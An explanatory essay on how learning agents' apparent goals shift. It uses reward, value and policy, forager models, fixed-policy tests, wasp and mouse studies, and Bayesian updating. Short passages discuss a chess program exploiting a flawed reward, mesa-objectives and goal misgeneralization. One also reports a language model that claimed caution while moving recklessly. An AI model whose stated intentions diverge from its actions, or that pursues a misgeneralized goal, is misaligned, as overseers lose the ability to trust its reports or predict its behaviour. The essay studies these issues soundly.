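# Learned and hard-coded behaviour: how an agent's apparent goals change with experience

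## Rewards, estimates and policies

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a mouse in a maze, a program that plays chess or a language model that operates a computer. Some agents respond to a given situation in the same way however it has turned out for them before. Others learn from the outcomes they experience and change how they respond. A learning agent may run from something at first and approach it a month later only because its estimate of the danger has changed, while what it stands to gain or lose has stayed the same. An observer who sees both episodes could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent has come to want something different.

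Telling such cases apart requires names for the parts of an agent. Most of these names come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from reward by trial and error. Researchers in the field have long exchanged ideas with psychologists and neuroscientists, and its terms apply to animals about as well as to machines.

### The parts of an agent

Everything outside the agent is its environment, and the two interact in a loop. The agent receives an observation, which may show only part of the environment, and chooses an action. The environment changes, partly as a result, and the agent receives a new observation and a single number, the reward. The agent learns how much reward followed its action, but not which action would have been correct. The reward may come long after the actions that earned it. A chess program, for example, might receive 0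 after every move until the game ends, then +1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a draw.

The reward function is the rule that scores what happens to the agent, and so defines what counts as doing well. A designer writes the reward function for a program, but an animal's body presumably computes its own, which observers cannot see directly. Reinforcement learning treats the reward function as part of the environment even when the agent's body computes it, because the agent cannot change it at will. A hungry animal, for example, cannot decide that hunger should be pleasant.

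A designer's intention can also differ from the reward the designer chooses. If a designer rewards a chess program for every piece it captures, the program may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats as a distinct case the situation where the goal belongs to the designer and the reward is a signal that the designer gives to a separate learner.

Reward is immediate. Value is the total future reward that the agent expects from a situation or an action. The walk to a feeding ground earns nothing at all, yet it has a high value if food usually lies at the end of it. For a sequence of rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the total is often a discounted sum,

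R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a unit of reward that arrives on the tenth step counts for about 0.39. Value is an expectation of this sum, since the future is uncertain, and it depends on what the agent will do in the meantime.

The agent receives rewards from the environment, but it has to estimate values and probabilities of danger itself. An estimate is the agent's current figure for how dangerous or rewarding something is, and it can be badly wrong. This matters because the agent has to choose by what it expects to happen, while the reward function scores what actually happens.

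The remaining part is the policy, the rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions. It may be as simple as a lookup table or involve a long search through possible plans. An observer usually sees only the actions and has to guess at the estimates and rewards behind them.

### A forager and a hidden predator

Suppose a forager lives in a safe refuge near a food site where a predator may be hiding. Each day it either visits the site or stays away. A visit is worth +1 if the forager eats and −10 if it is captured, in which case it gets no food that day. Staying away is worth 0. Capture is painful but not fatal, so the forager always gets to choose again the next day.

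Let p be the probability that the predator catches the forager on a visit. In the terms of this subject, p is the hazard of a visit, a hazard being the probability of harm during a given stretch of exposure. With probability 1 − p the forager gains 1, and with probability p it loses 10, so the expected reward of a visit is

(1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p.

Staying away brings a reward of 0, so visiting is better when 1 − 11p > 0, or when p is below 1/11 (about 9%). When p is exactly 1/11, eleven visits bring on average ten meals and one capture, so the ten units gained cancel the ten lost. More generally, if food is worth f and capture is worth −c, the threshold is f/(f + c), which falls when capture is worse or food is worth less.

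The forager does not know p, so it decides using an estimate. Suppose two foragers have the same reward function and follow the same rule, which is to visit whenever 1 − 11p is positive. One estimates the hazard at 5%, expects 0.45 from each visit, and goes every day. The other estimates it at 20%, expects to lose 1.2 per visit, and never goes. They behave in opposite ways even though they care about food and capture to the same degree. At most one of the estimates can be right. On average, the cautious forager forgoes 0.45 a day if the true hazard is 5%, and the bold one loses 1.2 per visit if it is 20%.

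Because of the threshold, behaviour is also only a rough guide to a forager's estimate. Foragers that put the hazard at 8% and 10% expect nearly the same reward per visit (+0.12 and −0.10), but the first goes to the site and the second stays at home. Foragers that put it at 20% and 60% differ much more in what they expect, but both stay at home.

In nature, the risk of a trip depends on several quantities, and an animal can misjudge any of them. *Leaving safety to visit a feeding site* models an animal that must cross exposed ground between its refuge and its food. At each time step outside, a predator appears with some probability. It then pursues the animal and has some probability of killing it at each step until the animal gets home, so distance matters a great deal. If, for illustration, the chance of a kill is 2% per step, a flight of four steps is fatal about 7.8% of the time and a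 flight of five steps about 9.6%. If a predator were certain to appear and the penalty for death were only 10, that extra step would raise the trip's risk above the 1/11 threshold.

The rat simulated in *Interrupting behaviour* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2018) resembles the forager even more closely. It feeds in a habitat where a hawk arrives with probability 0.01 per time step and then stays. Feeding earns +1 per step, but if the hawk is there, it catches the rat with probability 0.1 per step, for a reward of −100. The rat can also stop to assess the danger, which earns nothing but gives better information, or escape, which earns 0 and ends the task. Lloyd and Dayan compute the best policy, which maps the rat's estimate of the probability that the hawk has arrived to one of the three actions. The rat feeds when the estimate is low, assesses the danger when it is higher, and escapes when it is above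 one half. The same reward function and policy therefore produce what looks like greed, wariness or flight, depending on the rat's estimate.

Just below the point of escape, the rat continues to assess, although each step spent doing so carries an expected harm of almost 5 units (0.5 × 0.1 × 100) and brings in no food. It stays because escape would forfeit all later meals, and a habitat that is still free of hawks will on average remain free for another hundred steps. Staying therefore has a higher value than escaping, even though its immediate expected reward is negative. The forager's calculation is simpler because it counts each visit on its own, leaving out later meals and anything the forager might learn about the site.

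### What an observer sees

An agent's apparent goal is the goal that an observer would attribute to it from its behaviour over some period. Someone who watches the two foragers for a week sees one seek food and the other keep away from it, so the foragers have different apparent goals even though they have the same reward function. The definition includes a period because an agent that learns may seem to have one goal in its first week and another in its tenth.

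The extra term is needed because "goal" already has more than one meaning. In reinforcement learning it often means maximising total reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) quotes the reward hypothesis, which holds that this covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", and adds that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by those words. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that researchers in the field also use "goal" for concrete accomplishments, such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. The cautious forager and the bold one share a goal in the first sense, but only one of them has the goal of reaching the food in the second.

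An agent may also have an internal aim. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three objectives. The base objective is the criterion that training uses to score a system; in reinforcement learning this is generally the expected total reward. The mesa-objective is the criterion that the finished system itself uses when it searches among possible outputs or plans. The behavioural objective is the one that the system's behaviour appears to optimise, and it is the closest published concept to the apparent goal. Hubinger and colleagues define it more formally as what would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. An apparent goal, by contrast, is what an ordinary observer, who can be mistaken, would say the agent is pursuing after watching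 it for a while.

Their example of the red doors shows how the three can differ. A designer trains an agent in mazes and rewards it for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that aims at doors and an agent that aims at red things will behave identically and earn the same reward. The difference shows only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. Langosco, Koch and colleagues have since produced cases of this kind in networks that play simple video games (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

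An agent may also have no internal goal at all. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because someone designed it to, but doesn't search through options or have a goal of its own. Similarly, a forager that flees from every large shadow looks as if it seeks safety, but it may have only that reflex.

In the running example, the forager's internal aim matches the reward function because we assume it calculates with the true payoffs. This match isn't guaranteed in trained systems. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an agent may not take on the reward function it was trained with as its own goal. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* goes further and argues that reward for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever computations led the system to recognise rubbish and move towards it, and that the trained system will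 not come to value the reward signal itself. This may not hold for every kind of learner. An agent that explicitly computes expected reward, as the forager does, is a fairly clear counterexample to any very general version of the claim.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. They examine a definition on which a system has a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal predicts its behaviour well, and they test it on a mouse in a maze. If the maze contains no cheese, an observer cannot tell a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering at random. If there is cheese and the mouse runs to it, the goal might be this piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise holds that one system can generally be interpreted as an agent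 in many ways. The point is sound for a single stretch of behaviour, but some attributions are still better than others. If the cautious forager eats at once when someone puts food inside its refuge, that is evidence against the idea that it has no interest in food.

Above all, such an observer lacks the agent's estimate of the situation. People infer one another's estimates without much thought. *Mindreading in the balance* describes Sally, who wants her ring and reaches into the right-hand box, although the ring is in the left-hand one. Her action makes sense only to someone who knows that she is wrong about where the ring is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise assesses language models' goal-directed behaviour against their internal beliefs as well as the facts.

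The forager's payoffs show how large the error can be. Suppose an observer knows that the true hazard is 5%, assumes that the cautious forager knows it too, and sees it stay at home. At 5%, staying at home makes sense only if the penalty for capture exceeds 19. The observer will conclude that the animal fears predators nearly twice as much as it does, when it actually stays at home because it estimates the hazard at 20%.

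Suppose that after a month at home, the cautious forager starts to visit the site every day. Its estimate may have fallen below 1/11, whether or not the predator is still there. Its payoffs may have changed instead. With the estimate still at 20%, a visit becomes worthwhile once a meal is worth more than 2.5, as it might be to an animal close to starvation. Or, if the agent has an internal aim distinct from its reward function, that aim may have changed. In each case, an observer sees an animal that used to avoid the food now eating it, and has to work out which part of the agent has changed.

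## Hard-coded behaviour and how to tell it from learned behaviour

A forager that stays at home for a month and then starts visiting the food site every day has changed its behaviour, but it may not have learned anything. Perhaps it always followed the rule "stay at home in winter, go out in spring", and would have gone out on the same day whatever its earlier experience. An observer who wants to know whether the forager's estimate or its payoffs have changed should therefore first find out whether its experience contributed to the change in behaviour.

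### A test for fixed policies

A fixed policy is one whose response to a given present situation does not depend on past outcomes, whereas a learning agent's response does. To make this exact, let s be the present situation, h the history of outcomes so far, and P(a | s, h) the probability that the agent takes action a. The policy is fixed if

P(a | s, h) = P(a | s, h′)

for every action a, every situation s, and every two histories h and h′ that could have come before it. One pair of histories with different probabilities is enough to show that the policy is not fixed. The definition uses probabilities because many agents act partly at random. A forager that tosses a coin every morning will visit the site on some days and not on others, although its policy never changes.

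A researcher can apply this definition in an experiment. She catches half of a group of foragers on each of their first five visits to a site and lets the other half eat undisturbed. A week later she gives all of them access to the site, at the same hour and equally hungry, and counts how many go. If the captured foragers go less often, their past has changed their response, so they learn. If both halves go equally often, the behaviour may be hard-coded, but this evidence is weaker, because five captures may have been too few or the animal may learn only from other kinds of outcome.

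It is hard to decide what belongs to the present situation. The agent's body has to be included, since a starving forager and a full one are in different situations even at the same site. But hunger is also a result of past outcomes. The captured foragers missed five meals, and if the researcher doesn't make up for those meals, hunger alone could produce a difference between the groups. A workable rule is to count something as part of the present situation if it changes what the next visit is worth or how dangerous it is, as hunger and injury do. A memory of five captures changes only what the forager expects, so it counts as part of the history.

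### Braitenberg's vehicles

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described very simple agents with fixed policies in his book *Vehicles* (1984). His vehicle 2 is an imaginary cart with two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, each with its own motor. The more light falls on a sensor, the faster it drives the motor it is wired to. Each sensor drives the wheel on its own side in vehicle 2a and the wheel on the opposite side in vehicle 2b.

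A lamp stands ahead of the cart and a little to the right. The right sensor receives more light, so it drives its motor faster, say at speed 6, while the left sensor drives its motor at speed 4. In vehicle 2a, the faster motor turns the right wheel, so the cart swings left, away from the lamp. As the light fades, both motors slow down, and the cart ends up creeping in the dark. In vehicle 2b, the faster motor turns the left wheel, so the cart swings right, towards the lamp, and speeds up until it hits it. Braitenberg remarks that anyone watching would say both vehicles dislike the lamp, but that 2a is a coward and 2b is aggressive.

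The two vehicles differ only in their wiring, though these descriptions of them are natural. Neither has a reward function, an estimate of danger or a memory. If vehicle 2b hits a hundred lamps without damage, it will turn towards the next one exactly as it did towards the first, so its policy is fixed.

An agent with a fixed policy can still appear to change its goals. If the lamp is directly ahead, both of vehicle 2a's sensors receive the same light, both wheels turn at the same speed, and the "coward" drives straight into the lamp. Only the lamp's position has changed, but someone who had watched the vehicle flee twice before might conclude that it had overcome its fear. The wiring can also change without any learning. If a mechanic crosses the wires, the coward becomes an aggressor, whatever it has experienced before.

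### Changes that come without learning

Many video games contain an enemy that attacks until its health falls below some level, say 25 points out of 100, then runs away until its health recovers and attacks again. To a player who cannot see its health, the enemy will seem brave, then afraid, then brave again. Past fights affect its behaviour by changing its health, but health is part of its present situation, like hunger, because low health makes the next blow more likely to be fatal. To apply the test, a programmer can set the enemy's health to 60 and vary how its previous fights went. It attacks every time, even if it has lost its last nine fights to the same player, so its policy is fixed.

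A timer can have the same effect. An enemy that hides for the first minute of a game and then attacks will do so whether that minute went well or badly. Its clock reading is part of the present situation, because the clock would show the same time whatever the earlier outcomes were.

Maturation can change an animal's behaviour at a certain age, much as a timer would. Albrecht, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental analysis of visually evoked defensive behavior identifies age and sex-specific responses*, showed a dark disc that expands overhead like an approaching bird of prey to mice of five ages, from 17 days to four months. Among one-month-old males, 56% ran straight to the shelter at least once in five trials, and 25% froze without running. Among two-month-old males, the figures were 8% and 83%. No mouse had seen the disc before its first day of testing, so the change from running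 to freezing can't have come from learning about it, although the older mice had another month of general experience.

Albrecht and colleagues also retested the same mice a day later. Among two-month-olds, the median male's response rate fell from 40% of trials to 10%, and the median female's fell from 60% to 30%. One day of growth can hardly account for these drops, so experience is the likely cause here. The design is useful because it compares mice of different ages with the same experience, and mice of nearly the same age with different experience. Filming one mouse for two months would not separate the effects of age and experience.

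A group's behaviour can also change while no member's does. Suppose 100 birds in a park take off when a walker comes within 30 metres, and another 100 wait until the walker is within 10. The average distance is 20 metres. If half of the timid birds move away each year, the average falls to about 16.7 metres after one year and 14 after two. Each bird still takes off at the same distance as before, though a visitor might think the birds have got used to people. To tell whether individual birds have changed, a researcher has to mark them and follow them. If only bold birds stay to breed and their chicks inherit the boldness, the population's behaviour will depend on past outcomes, although no single bird's does. Whether the policy is fixed therefore depends on whether the bird or the population counts as the agent.

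The hardest case for the definition is a rule that takes the agent's whole history as its input. Two foragers might both follow the rule "visit the site unless more than one in eleven of your visits so far ended in capture." This rule is a fixed function from histories to actions. But if the predator has caught one forager twice in ten visits and has never caught the other, the first stays at home while the second visits the same site, so by the test they learn.

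In every learning program, the code that updates the program's estimates stays the same while the estimates change. Similarly, a language model can respond to earlier parts of a conversation without any change to its network. "Hard-coded" is therefore ambiguous, because a rule that a programmer wrote in advance, or that an animal was born with, may still make behaviour depend on experience.

To distinguish learning agents from fixed ones, we have to count memories of outcomes, such as the forager's tally of captures, as part of an agent's history rather than its present situation. If the tally were part of the present situation, we could describe the forager as following a fixed rule, but we could describe every agent that way, and none would ever count as learning. This is because the past can affect what an agent does now only through a trace it has left in, for example, a brain, a computer's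 memory or a notebook, and that trace is always present when the agent acts.

A learned policy can also stop changing with experience. Engineers may train a network on millions of games and then stop updating it. If the network also keeps no record of earlier games, it will respond to a given position in the same way however many games it later loses.

### The digger wasp

The best-known example of hard-coded behaviour in an animal comes from digger wasps of the genus *Sphex*. A female paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to the threshold of her burrow. She goes inside, comes out again and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and goes inside again. The engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote in 1963 that this was once repeated forty times, always with the same result. The philosopher Daniel Dennett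 and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only looks intelligent.

Moving the cricket while the wasp is inside is a fairly good version of the test. The scene at the threshold is nearly the same each time, and the main difference is how often she has already gone inside and come back out to find the cricket moved. If her policy is fixed, she should be as likely to go inside on the fortieth occasion as on the first.

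Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the tale to its origin and found that the evidence was mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also reported that wasps in another colony of the same species dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the trick on a related species. Their wasp pulled her prey in on the fifth occasion on the first day, after four removals on the next, and after seven on the last. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable source, a popular biology book, described it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

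The most systematic study Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's from 1985. She tested 31 wasps and moved each one's prey to 15 different places in turn. Twelve wasps went back inside all 15 times, ten stopped repeating this and dragged the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. As Keijzer concludes, the popular story is therefore wrong as a general description of digger wasps.

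The ten wasps may not have learned. A wasp with a fixed policy might occasionally skip the visit at random. If the chance were 4% on each trial, about 54% of wasps would last all fifteen trials (0.96¹⁵ ≈ 0.54). Of Brockmann's 22 wasps that either finished or broke out, 12 finished, which is about 55%. Her totals therefore fit a policy that is unaffected by earlier removals. They also fit some wasps being born more persistent than others. It would be evidence of learning if wasps became more likely to break out with each removal, or if a wasp broke out sooner each day. The Peckhams' wasp took longer to break out on the last day than on the first.

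Going back inside may also be less foolish than it looks. Brockmann thought it was an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner pointed out that some digger wasps use the visit to turn round, which they have to do before they can take hold of the prey. Wasps of the same family also do much better on other tasks. Gerard Baerends found in the 1930s that a digger wasp with several nests inspects each one and uses what she finds to adjust how many caterpillars she brings to it for the rest of that day and even the next. So even if her response to a displaced caterpillar were completely fixed, we couldn't conclude that everything else she does is fixed too.

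### Inborn flight that experience revises

Laboratory mice give clearer results. Many run for shelter or freeze when they first see the expanding disc, although no bird has ever attacked them. The response is inborn but not necessarily fixed, and several laboratories have in effect tested whether it is.

In *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice*, Lenzi, Cossell and colleagues (2022) put mice in a box half a metre long with a shelter at one end, and showed them the disc when they went to the other end. Mice that had never seen it fled on 125 of 132 trials. Other mice first spent about 16 minutes behind a partition that cut them off from the shelter, while the disc appeared 24 times, faintly at first and then more and more distinctly, and nothing bad followed. After the experimenters removed the partition, these mice fled from the disc on only 6 of 177 trials.

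The two groups faced the same disc in the same box, so the difference must come from their earlier experience. Tiredness doesn't explain it, because the effect was still there two weeks later, although only four mice were tested after that long. The learning was specific to the disc. Trained mice still fled from a burst of noise on 11 of 12 trials, and they retreated from a live cricket about as often as untrained mice did.

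Lenzi and colleagues then asked whether this was just a matter of seeing the disc often enough. They showed some mice the disc three times with the shelter open, and the mice fled every time. Within 12 minutes, these mice began the same training as the others. Although they had seen the disc more often, they still fled on 13 of 18 trials after training, compared with 1 of 30 for mice without the early escapes. When a day passed between the escapes and the training, mice fled on only 4 of 18 trials. The number of harmless discs therefore can't fully explain the results. The researchers suspect that fleeing temporarily strengthens the pathways that trigger flight.

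Inborn behaviour also varied with experience unrelated to the disc. After a month in a large group, mice new to the disc fled on only 26 of 45 trials, compared with 59 of 60 for mice that had spent as long alone in standard cages. Untrained animals can therefore differ in an inborn response, so a test of learning needs control animals that have lived under the same conditions as the trained ones.

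A natural interpretation is that mice start life with a high estimate of the danger from a looming shape and lower it when nothing happens. This initial estimate, together with its uncertainty, is called a prior. But a reflex that weakens with use would also produce flight at first and indifference later. Telling the two explanations apart requires observing how mice respond when the disc does turn out to be dangerous.

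Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025) did this with electric shocks in *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*. They first showed mice repeated series of harmless discs on six days. Afterwards, the disc no longer significantly increased freezing or sheltering, so by their measures extinction, the fading of a fear response when the feared thing proves harmless, was complete. Control mice that had spent the same time in the arena without discs still responded. The fear stayed low three weeks later and in a new arena, whereas a learned fear that has faded typically returns under those conditions.

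Some of the mice then received a single mild foot shock at the end of a series of discs. A day later, the disc made them freeze again, though they did not resume sheltering. Mice that received only the shock or only the disc did not recover their fear. This comparison is close to an ideal version of the test, because all the mice had been through the same extinction and differed only in what happened on one later day. It is also evidence against the idea that the reflex had simply worn out. A startling event on its own typically revives a response that has faded through repetition, but here the shock worked only when paired with the disc.

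In a repeat of the procedure, the disc darkened without expanding. Mice noticed it but did not fear it, and after days of harmless exposure, pairing it with a shock did not make them afraid. The expanding disc had appeared just as often without harm, yet one shock was enough to make mice fear it. This is good evidence that evolution has supplied more than a starting level of fear, and it suggests that evolution also affects how readily a mouse comes to fear a particular thing.

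Brain recordings show that the fear that returned differed from the original fear. Two midbrain regions that drive the inborn response reacted less to the disc after extinction, and their reaction did not recover when the freezing returned. When Conway and colleagues silenced a group of cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, mice still froze at the disc on their first encounter, but no longer froze after the shock training. The mice freeze at the same disc at the start and at the end, so an observer who only watched them could not tell that the freezing depends on different cells.

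The training does not erase the instinct either. Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Overwriting an instinct*, trained mice with much the same partition method and used light to silence parts of the brain. When they silenced certain higher areas of the visual cortex during training, the mice did not learn and went on fleeing. When they silenced the same areas after training, the mice remained calm, so these areas were necessary for learning but not for using what the mice had learned. The change was deeper in the brain, in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, whose cells inhibit the escape circuit. Silencing that region in trained mice made them flee again, and they stopped fleeing as soon as the silencing ended.

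The title is thus slightly misleading, because the instinct remains intact under the inhibition. Mederos and colleagues also produced the trained behaviour without training. When they activated the relevant inhibitory cells in mice that had never seen the disc, the mice fled less. Like crossing the wires in Braitenberg's vehicle, this changes what the animal does without changing the outcomes it has experienced. The same calm behaviour can therefore come from learning or from an intervention on the brain, and an observer would need to know the animal's history to tell which.

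Inborn flight also uses what a mouse has learned about its surroundings. Vale, Evans and Branco (2017), in *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, put mice in a round arena with twenty holes, only one of which led to a shelter. When a threat appeared, the mice ran almost straight to the shelter, even when the threat was a disc that lay in their path. One visit was enough for them to remember its location, and the shortest such visit lasted 18 seconds. When the experimenters removed a shelter from the centre of the arena and sounded an alarm, the mice ran to the empty spot and waited there, although mice normally avoid open ground.

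The response also changed when the experimenters closed the shelter. Once the mice had had time to discover this, the disc made them freeze on 71% of trials and flee on 11%. They fled again when the experimenters reopened the shelter. The mice may have been equally frightened throughout and frozen because they had nowhere to go, but an observer who didn't know the shelter had been closed and reopened might infer that their level of fear had changed.

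### Mice and trained agents in the same maze

If evolution gives a mouse a prior about danger, a program without one should behave differently in the same place. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight mice with agents trained by reinforcement learning. The thirsty mice crossed a hexagonal arena full of obstacles to reach water. A robot hunted them, heading for wherever it had last seen the mouse or searching places hidden from its view, and blasted them with air if it got close enough. The trained agents controlled a simulated mouse in a copy of the arena and could see the simulated robot only when it was in their field of view. They learned with TD-MPC2, an algorithm that builds a model of its environment and uses it to plan.

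The mice reached the water without capture on 86% of runs and the agents on about 80%, but they behaved very differently. The mice visited 77% of the arena and the agents 21.3%. About 70% of the mice's paths followed the walls, and none of the agents' did. The mice often paused near the entrance or behind obstacles when the robot was out of sight, while the agents headed straight for the goal and took about half as many steps (7.09 on average, against 14.04). After a single air blast, the mice avoided the robot immediately and persistently, while the agents typically needed several blasts before they changed their behaviour.

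Han and colleagues attribute this last difference to the mice's evolutionary history, since the networks had to learn from scratch. This is plausible, particularly since the expanding disc experiments suggest that mice fear some things before being harmed by them. An animal that already suspects large pursuing objects are dangerous needs little evidence to be convinced. But the comparison with the agents doesn't establish this explanation. Neural networks of this kind adjust their estimates in small steps, so they may need several blasts to learn what one blast is enough to show. The mice may also have disliked the blast more than the agents' rewards implied.

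The simulation gave +1 for reaching the goal without capture and −1 for an air blast. Han and colleagues chose equal sizes because the water and the air were both fairly mild stimuli, but they did not measure how a mouse weighs one against the other. With equal rewards and penalties, the forager's threshold f/(f + c) is one half, so a run is worth making whenever the chance of capture is below 50%. If the mouse dislikes a blast ten times as much as it likes the water, the threshold is 1/11. The mice's caution could therefore come from a higher estimate of the danger, a greater dislike of the blast, or both.

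The agents' boldness may have been correct for the rewards they received. If every failed run counts as one capture, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per run. A mouse scored the same way would earn 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. But the mouse takes about seven steps longer, and discounting reduces the value of a later reward. If the reward arrives at the end of the run, the direct route is worth more whenever γ⁷ is less than 0.6/0.72, that is, when γ is below about 0.974. Han and colleagues say that the agents lack a "self-preservation instinct", but the agents may just have been making a sensible trade between speed and safety. Capture subtracted one point, and nothing in the simulation corresponded to death. Han and colleagues suggest that the absence of irreversible outcomes may explain the difference between the agents and the mice.

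Han and colleagues then modified the agents in two ways to make them behave more like mice. Agents of this type store their experiences and train on samples of them. The first modification multiplied the penalty for capture by 200 whenever an agent trained on a stored capture. They compare this to the way trauma strengthens memory. In the forager's calculation, however, it changes the payoffs by raising the penalty for capture from 1 to 200, which lowers the threshold from one half to 1/201, or about 0.5%. The modified agents explored more widely and kept closer to the walls, but still didn't wait at the entrance.

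The second modification lowered the value of situations in which the agent's possible actions differed greatly in expected reward. These differences grow sharply when the robot appears or comes near, since one move may then lead to safety and another to capture. With both modifications, the overlap between the places the agents and the mice visited rose from 20.9% to 86.1%. The modified agents waited near the start on about 32% of runs, compared with 28% for mice and none for the original agents. Their runs averaged 13.89 steps, almost exactly as many as the mice's.

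The 86.1% figure overstates the resemblance, because it measures only which places an agent visited, not how often or in what order. The modified agents still used the middle of the arena more than mice did, and their behaviour was sensitive to the size of the added penalty. More importantly, both modifications changed what the agents were trying to maximise, and neither gave them a better initial estimate of the danger. Penalising capture and uncertainty more heavily can therefore produce mouse-like caution, but this does not establish how mice come to be cautious.

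Han and colleagues also tried prioritised replay, a standard method that makes an agent train more often on its most informative experiences. It sped up learning but had little effect on how the agents ended up behaving. This result makes sense if the agents were already close to the best policy for their rewards, since learning faster would only bring them to the same policy sooner.

In a smaller trial, the researchers let a language model, which they call ChatGPT-4, control the simulated mouse. At each step it received a description of the task and a picture of the arena, which showed the robot only when it was in view. The model wrote that it was moving cautiously and staying alert to the unseen predator, but it entered the arena without any apparent precautions, much like the trained agents. It took evasive action only once the robot appeared. Han and colleagues suggest that such models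 may lack something like an animal's anxiety and fear. The evidence for this is weak, because they ran only a few trials due to the cost and the model is now several generations old. Still, the mismatch between the model's words and its movements is a reason for observers not to treat what a model writes as a reliable guide to how it will behave.

To separate the mice's priors from their payoffs, researchers would have to vary one while holding the other constant. They could measure how much water a mouse will give up to avoid a blast it knows is coming, then give the simulated agents the same payoffs. Or they could keep the payoffs at +1 and −1 and first train the agents in other arenas with much more dangerous robots. If those agents then entered the original maze cautiously and changed course after one blast, it would show that a prior can produce this part of the mice's behaviour without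 any extra dislike of capture.

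## How changing estimates turn avoidance into approach

A forager's prior determines its initial estimate of the danger and how quickly experience changes that estimate. The prior therefore affects how soon, if ever, the estimate falls below 1/11 and the forager begins to visit the food site.

### A forager that watches

Suppose the cautious forager can see the food site from its refuge. Every day another forager visits the site, and the cautious one sees whether the predator attacks. Assume that the predator is equally dangerous to both foragers and that the danger doesn't change from day to day.

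The cautious forager starts with a Beta(1,4) prior. A Beta distribution spreads belief over all possible values of a probability, and its two numbers work like counts, so the forager behaves as if it had already seen one attack and four safe visits. It therefore estimates the hazard at 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. At that estimate a visit is worth −1.2, so the forager stays at home.

Under Bayes' rule, the forager should revise this belief by multiplying the weight on each possible hazard p by the probability of its latest observation given p. Beta(1,4) gives each p a weight proportional to (1 − p)³. A safe visit has probability 1 − p, so after one the weight is proportional to (1 − p)⁴, which is Beta(1,5). High hazards lose the most weight. The weight on p = 50% halves, while the weight on p = 5% falls by only a twentieth. Each safe observation adds 1 to the second number in this way, and each attack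 adds 1 to the first.

After n safe observations, the estimate is 1/(5 + n). After six, it is 1/11 and a visit is worth exactly 0. After seven, it falls to 1/12 and a visit is worth about +0.08, so the forager visits.

How long this takes depends on the strength of the prior as well as the initial estimate. A forager with the prior Beta(10,40) also puts the hazard at 20%, but it behaves as if it had seen fifty visits instead of five. Its estimate after n safe observations is 10/(50 + n), which falls below 1/11 only after 61 observations. Both foragers stay at home for the first week, so an observer can't tell them apart, even though after six safe observations the first puts the hazard at about 9% and the second at about 18%.

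The new behaviour may also be wrong. If the true hazard is 20%, seven safe visits in a row will still happen about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). After such a run, the forager will start going to a site where it loses 1.2 per visit on average.

### The learner and the timer

A timer is an agent that avoids the site seven times and then visits it, whatever has happened there. It follows a fixed policy, unlike the forager, which learns. If all seven observations are safe and the forager stays at home while indifferent, the two agents behave identically. With a true hazard of 5%, all seven observations are safe about 70% of the time (0.95⁷), so an observer who watches both agents for eight days will usually see no difference between them.

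An attack separates them. The table follows the learner's estimate when every observation is safe and when the third one is an attack.

| Observations so far | Estimate, all safe | Value of a visit | Estimate, third an attack | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | −1.20 | 20.0% | −1.20 |
| 2 | 14.3% | −0.57 | 14.3% | −0.57 |
| 3 | 12.5% | −0.38 | 25.0% | −1.75 |
| 6 | 9.1% | 0 | 18.2% | −1.00 |
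| 7 | 8.3% | +0.08 | 16.7% | −0.83 |
| 17 | 4.5% | +0.50 | 9.1% | 0 |
| 18 | 4.3% | +0.52 | 8.7% | +0.04 |

With one attack among n observations, the estimate is 2/(5 + n), so the learner needs 18 observations in all before it visits, while the timer still needs seven. Each further attack adds another eleven observations to the learner's wait, made up of the attack itself and the ten safe visits needed to balance one capture at these payoffs.

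To test this without waiting for an attack, a researcher could put a screen between the refuge and the site. The learner can't see the site, so its estimate doesn't change and it stays in the refuge as long as the screen is up. An agent that only counts days would still go out on the eighth day.

### Learning from errors

The forager has to keep two counts and apply Bayes' rule to them. Many models of animals and machines use a simpler rule, which stores only the estimate itself:

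estimate ← estimate + α(outcome − estimate)

The outcome is 1 for an attack and 0 for a safe visit. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the agent expected. The learning rate α is the fraction of that gap the agent closes each time. If α is 0.1 and the estimate is 20%, a safe visit lowers the estimate to 18%, while an attack would raise it to 28%.

A forager that uses this rule also changes from avoidance to approach. After n safe observations its estimate is 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 1/11 at the eighth observation, one later than under Bayes' rule. If the third observation is an attack, the forager needs 13 observations in all, compared with 18 under Bayes' rule.

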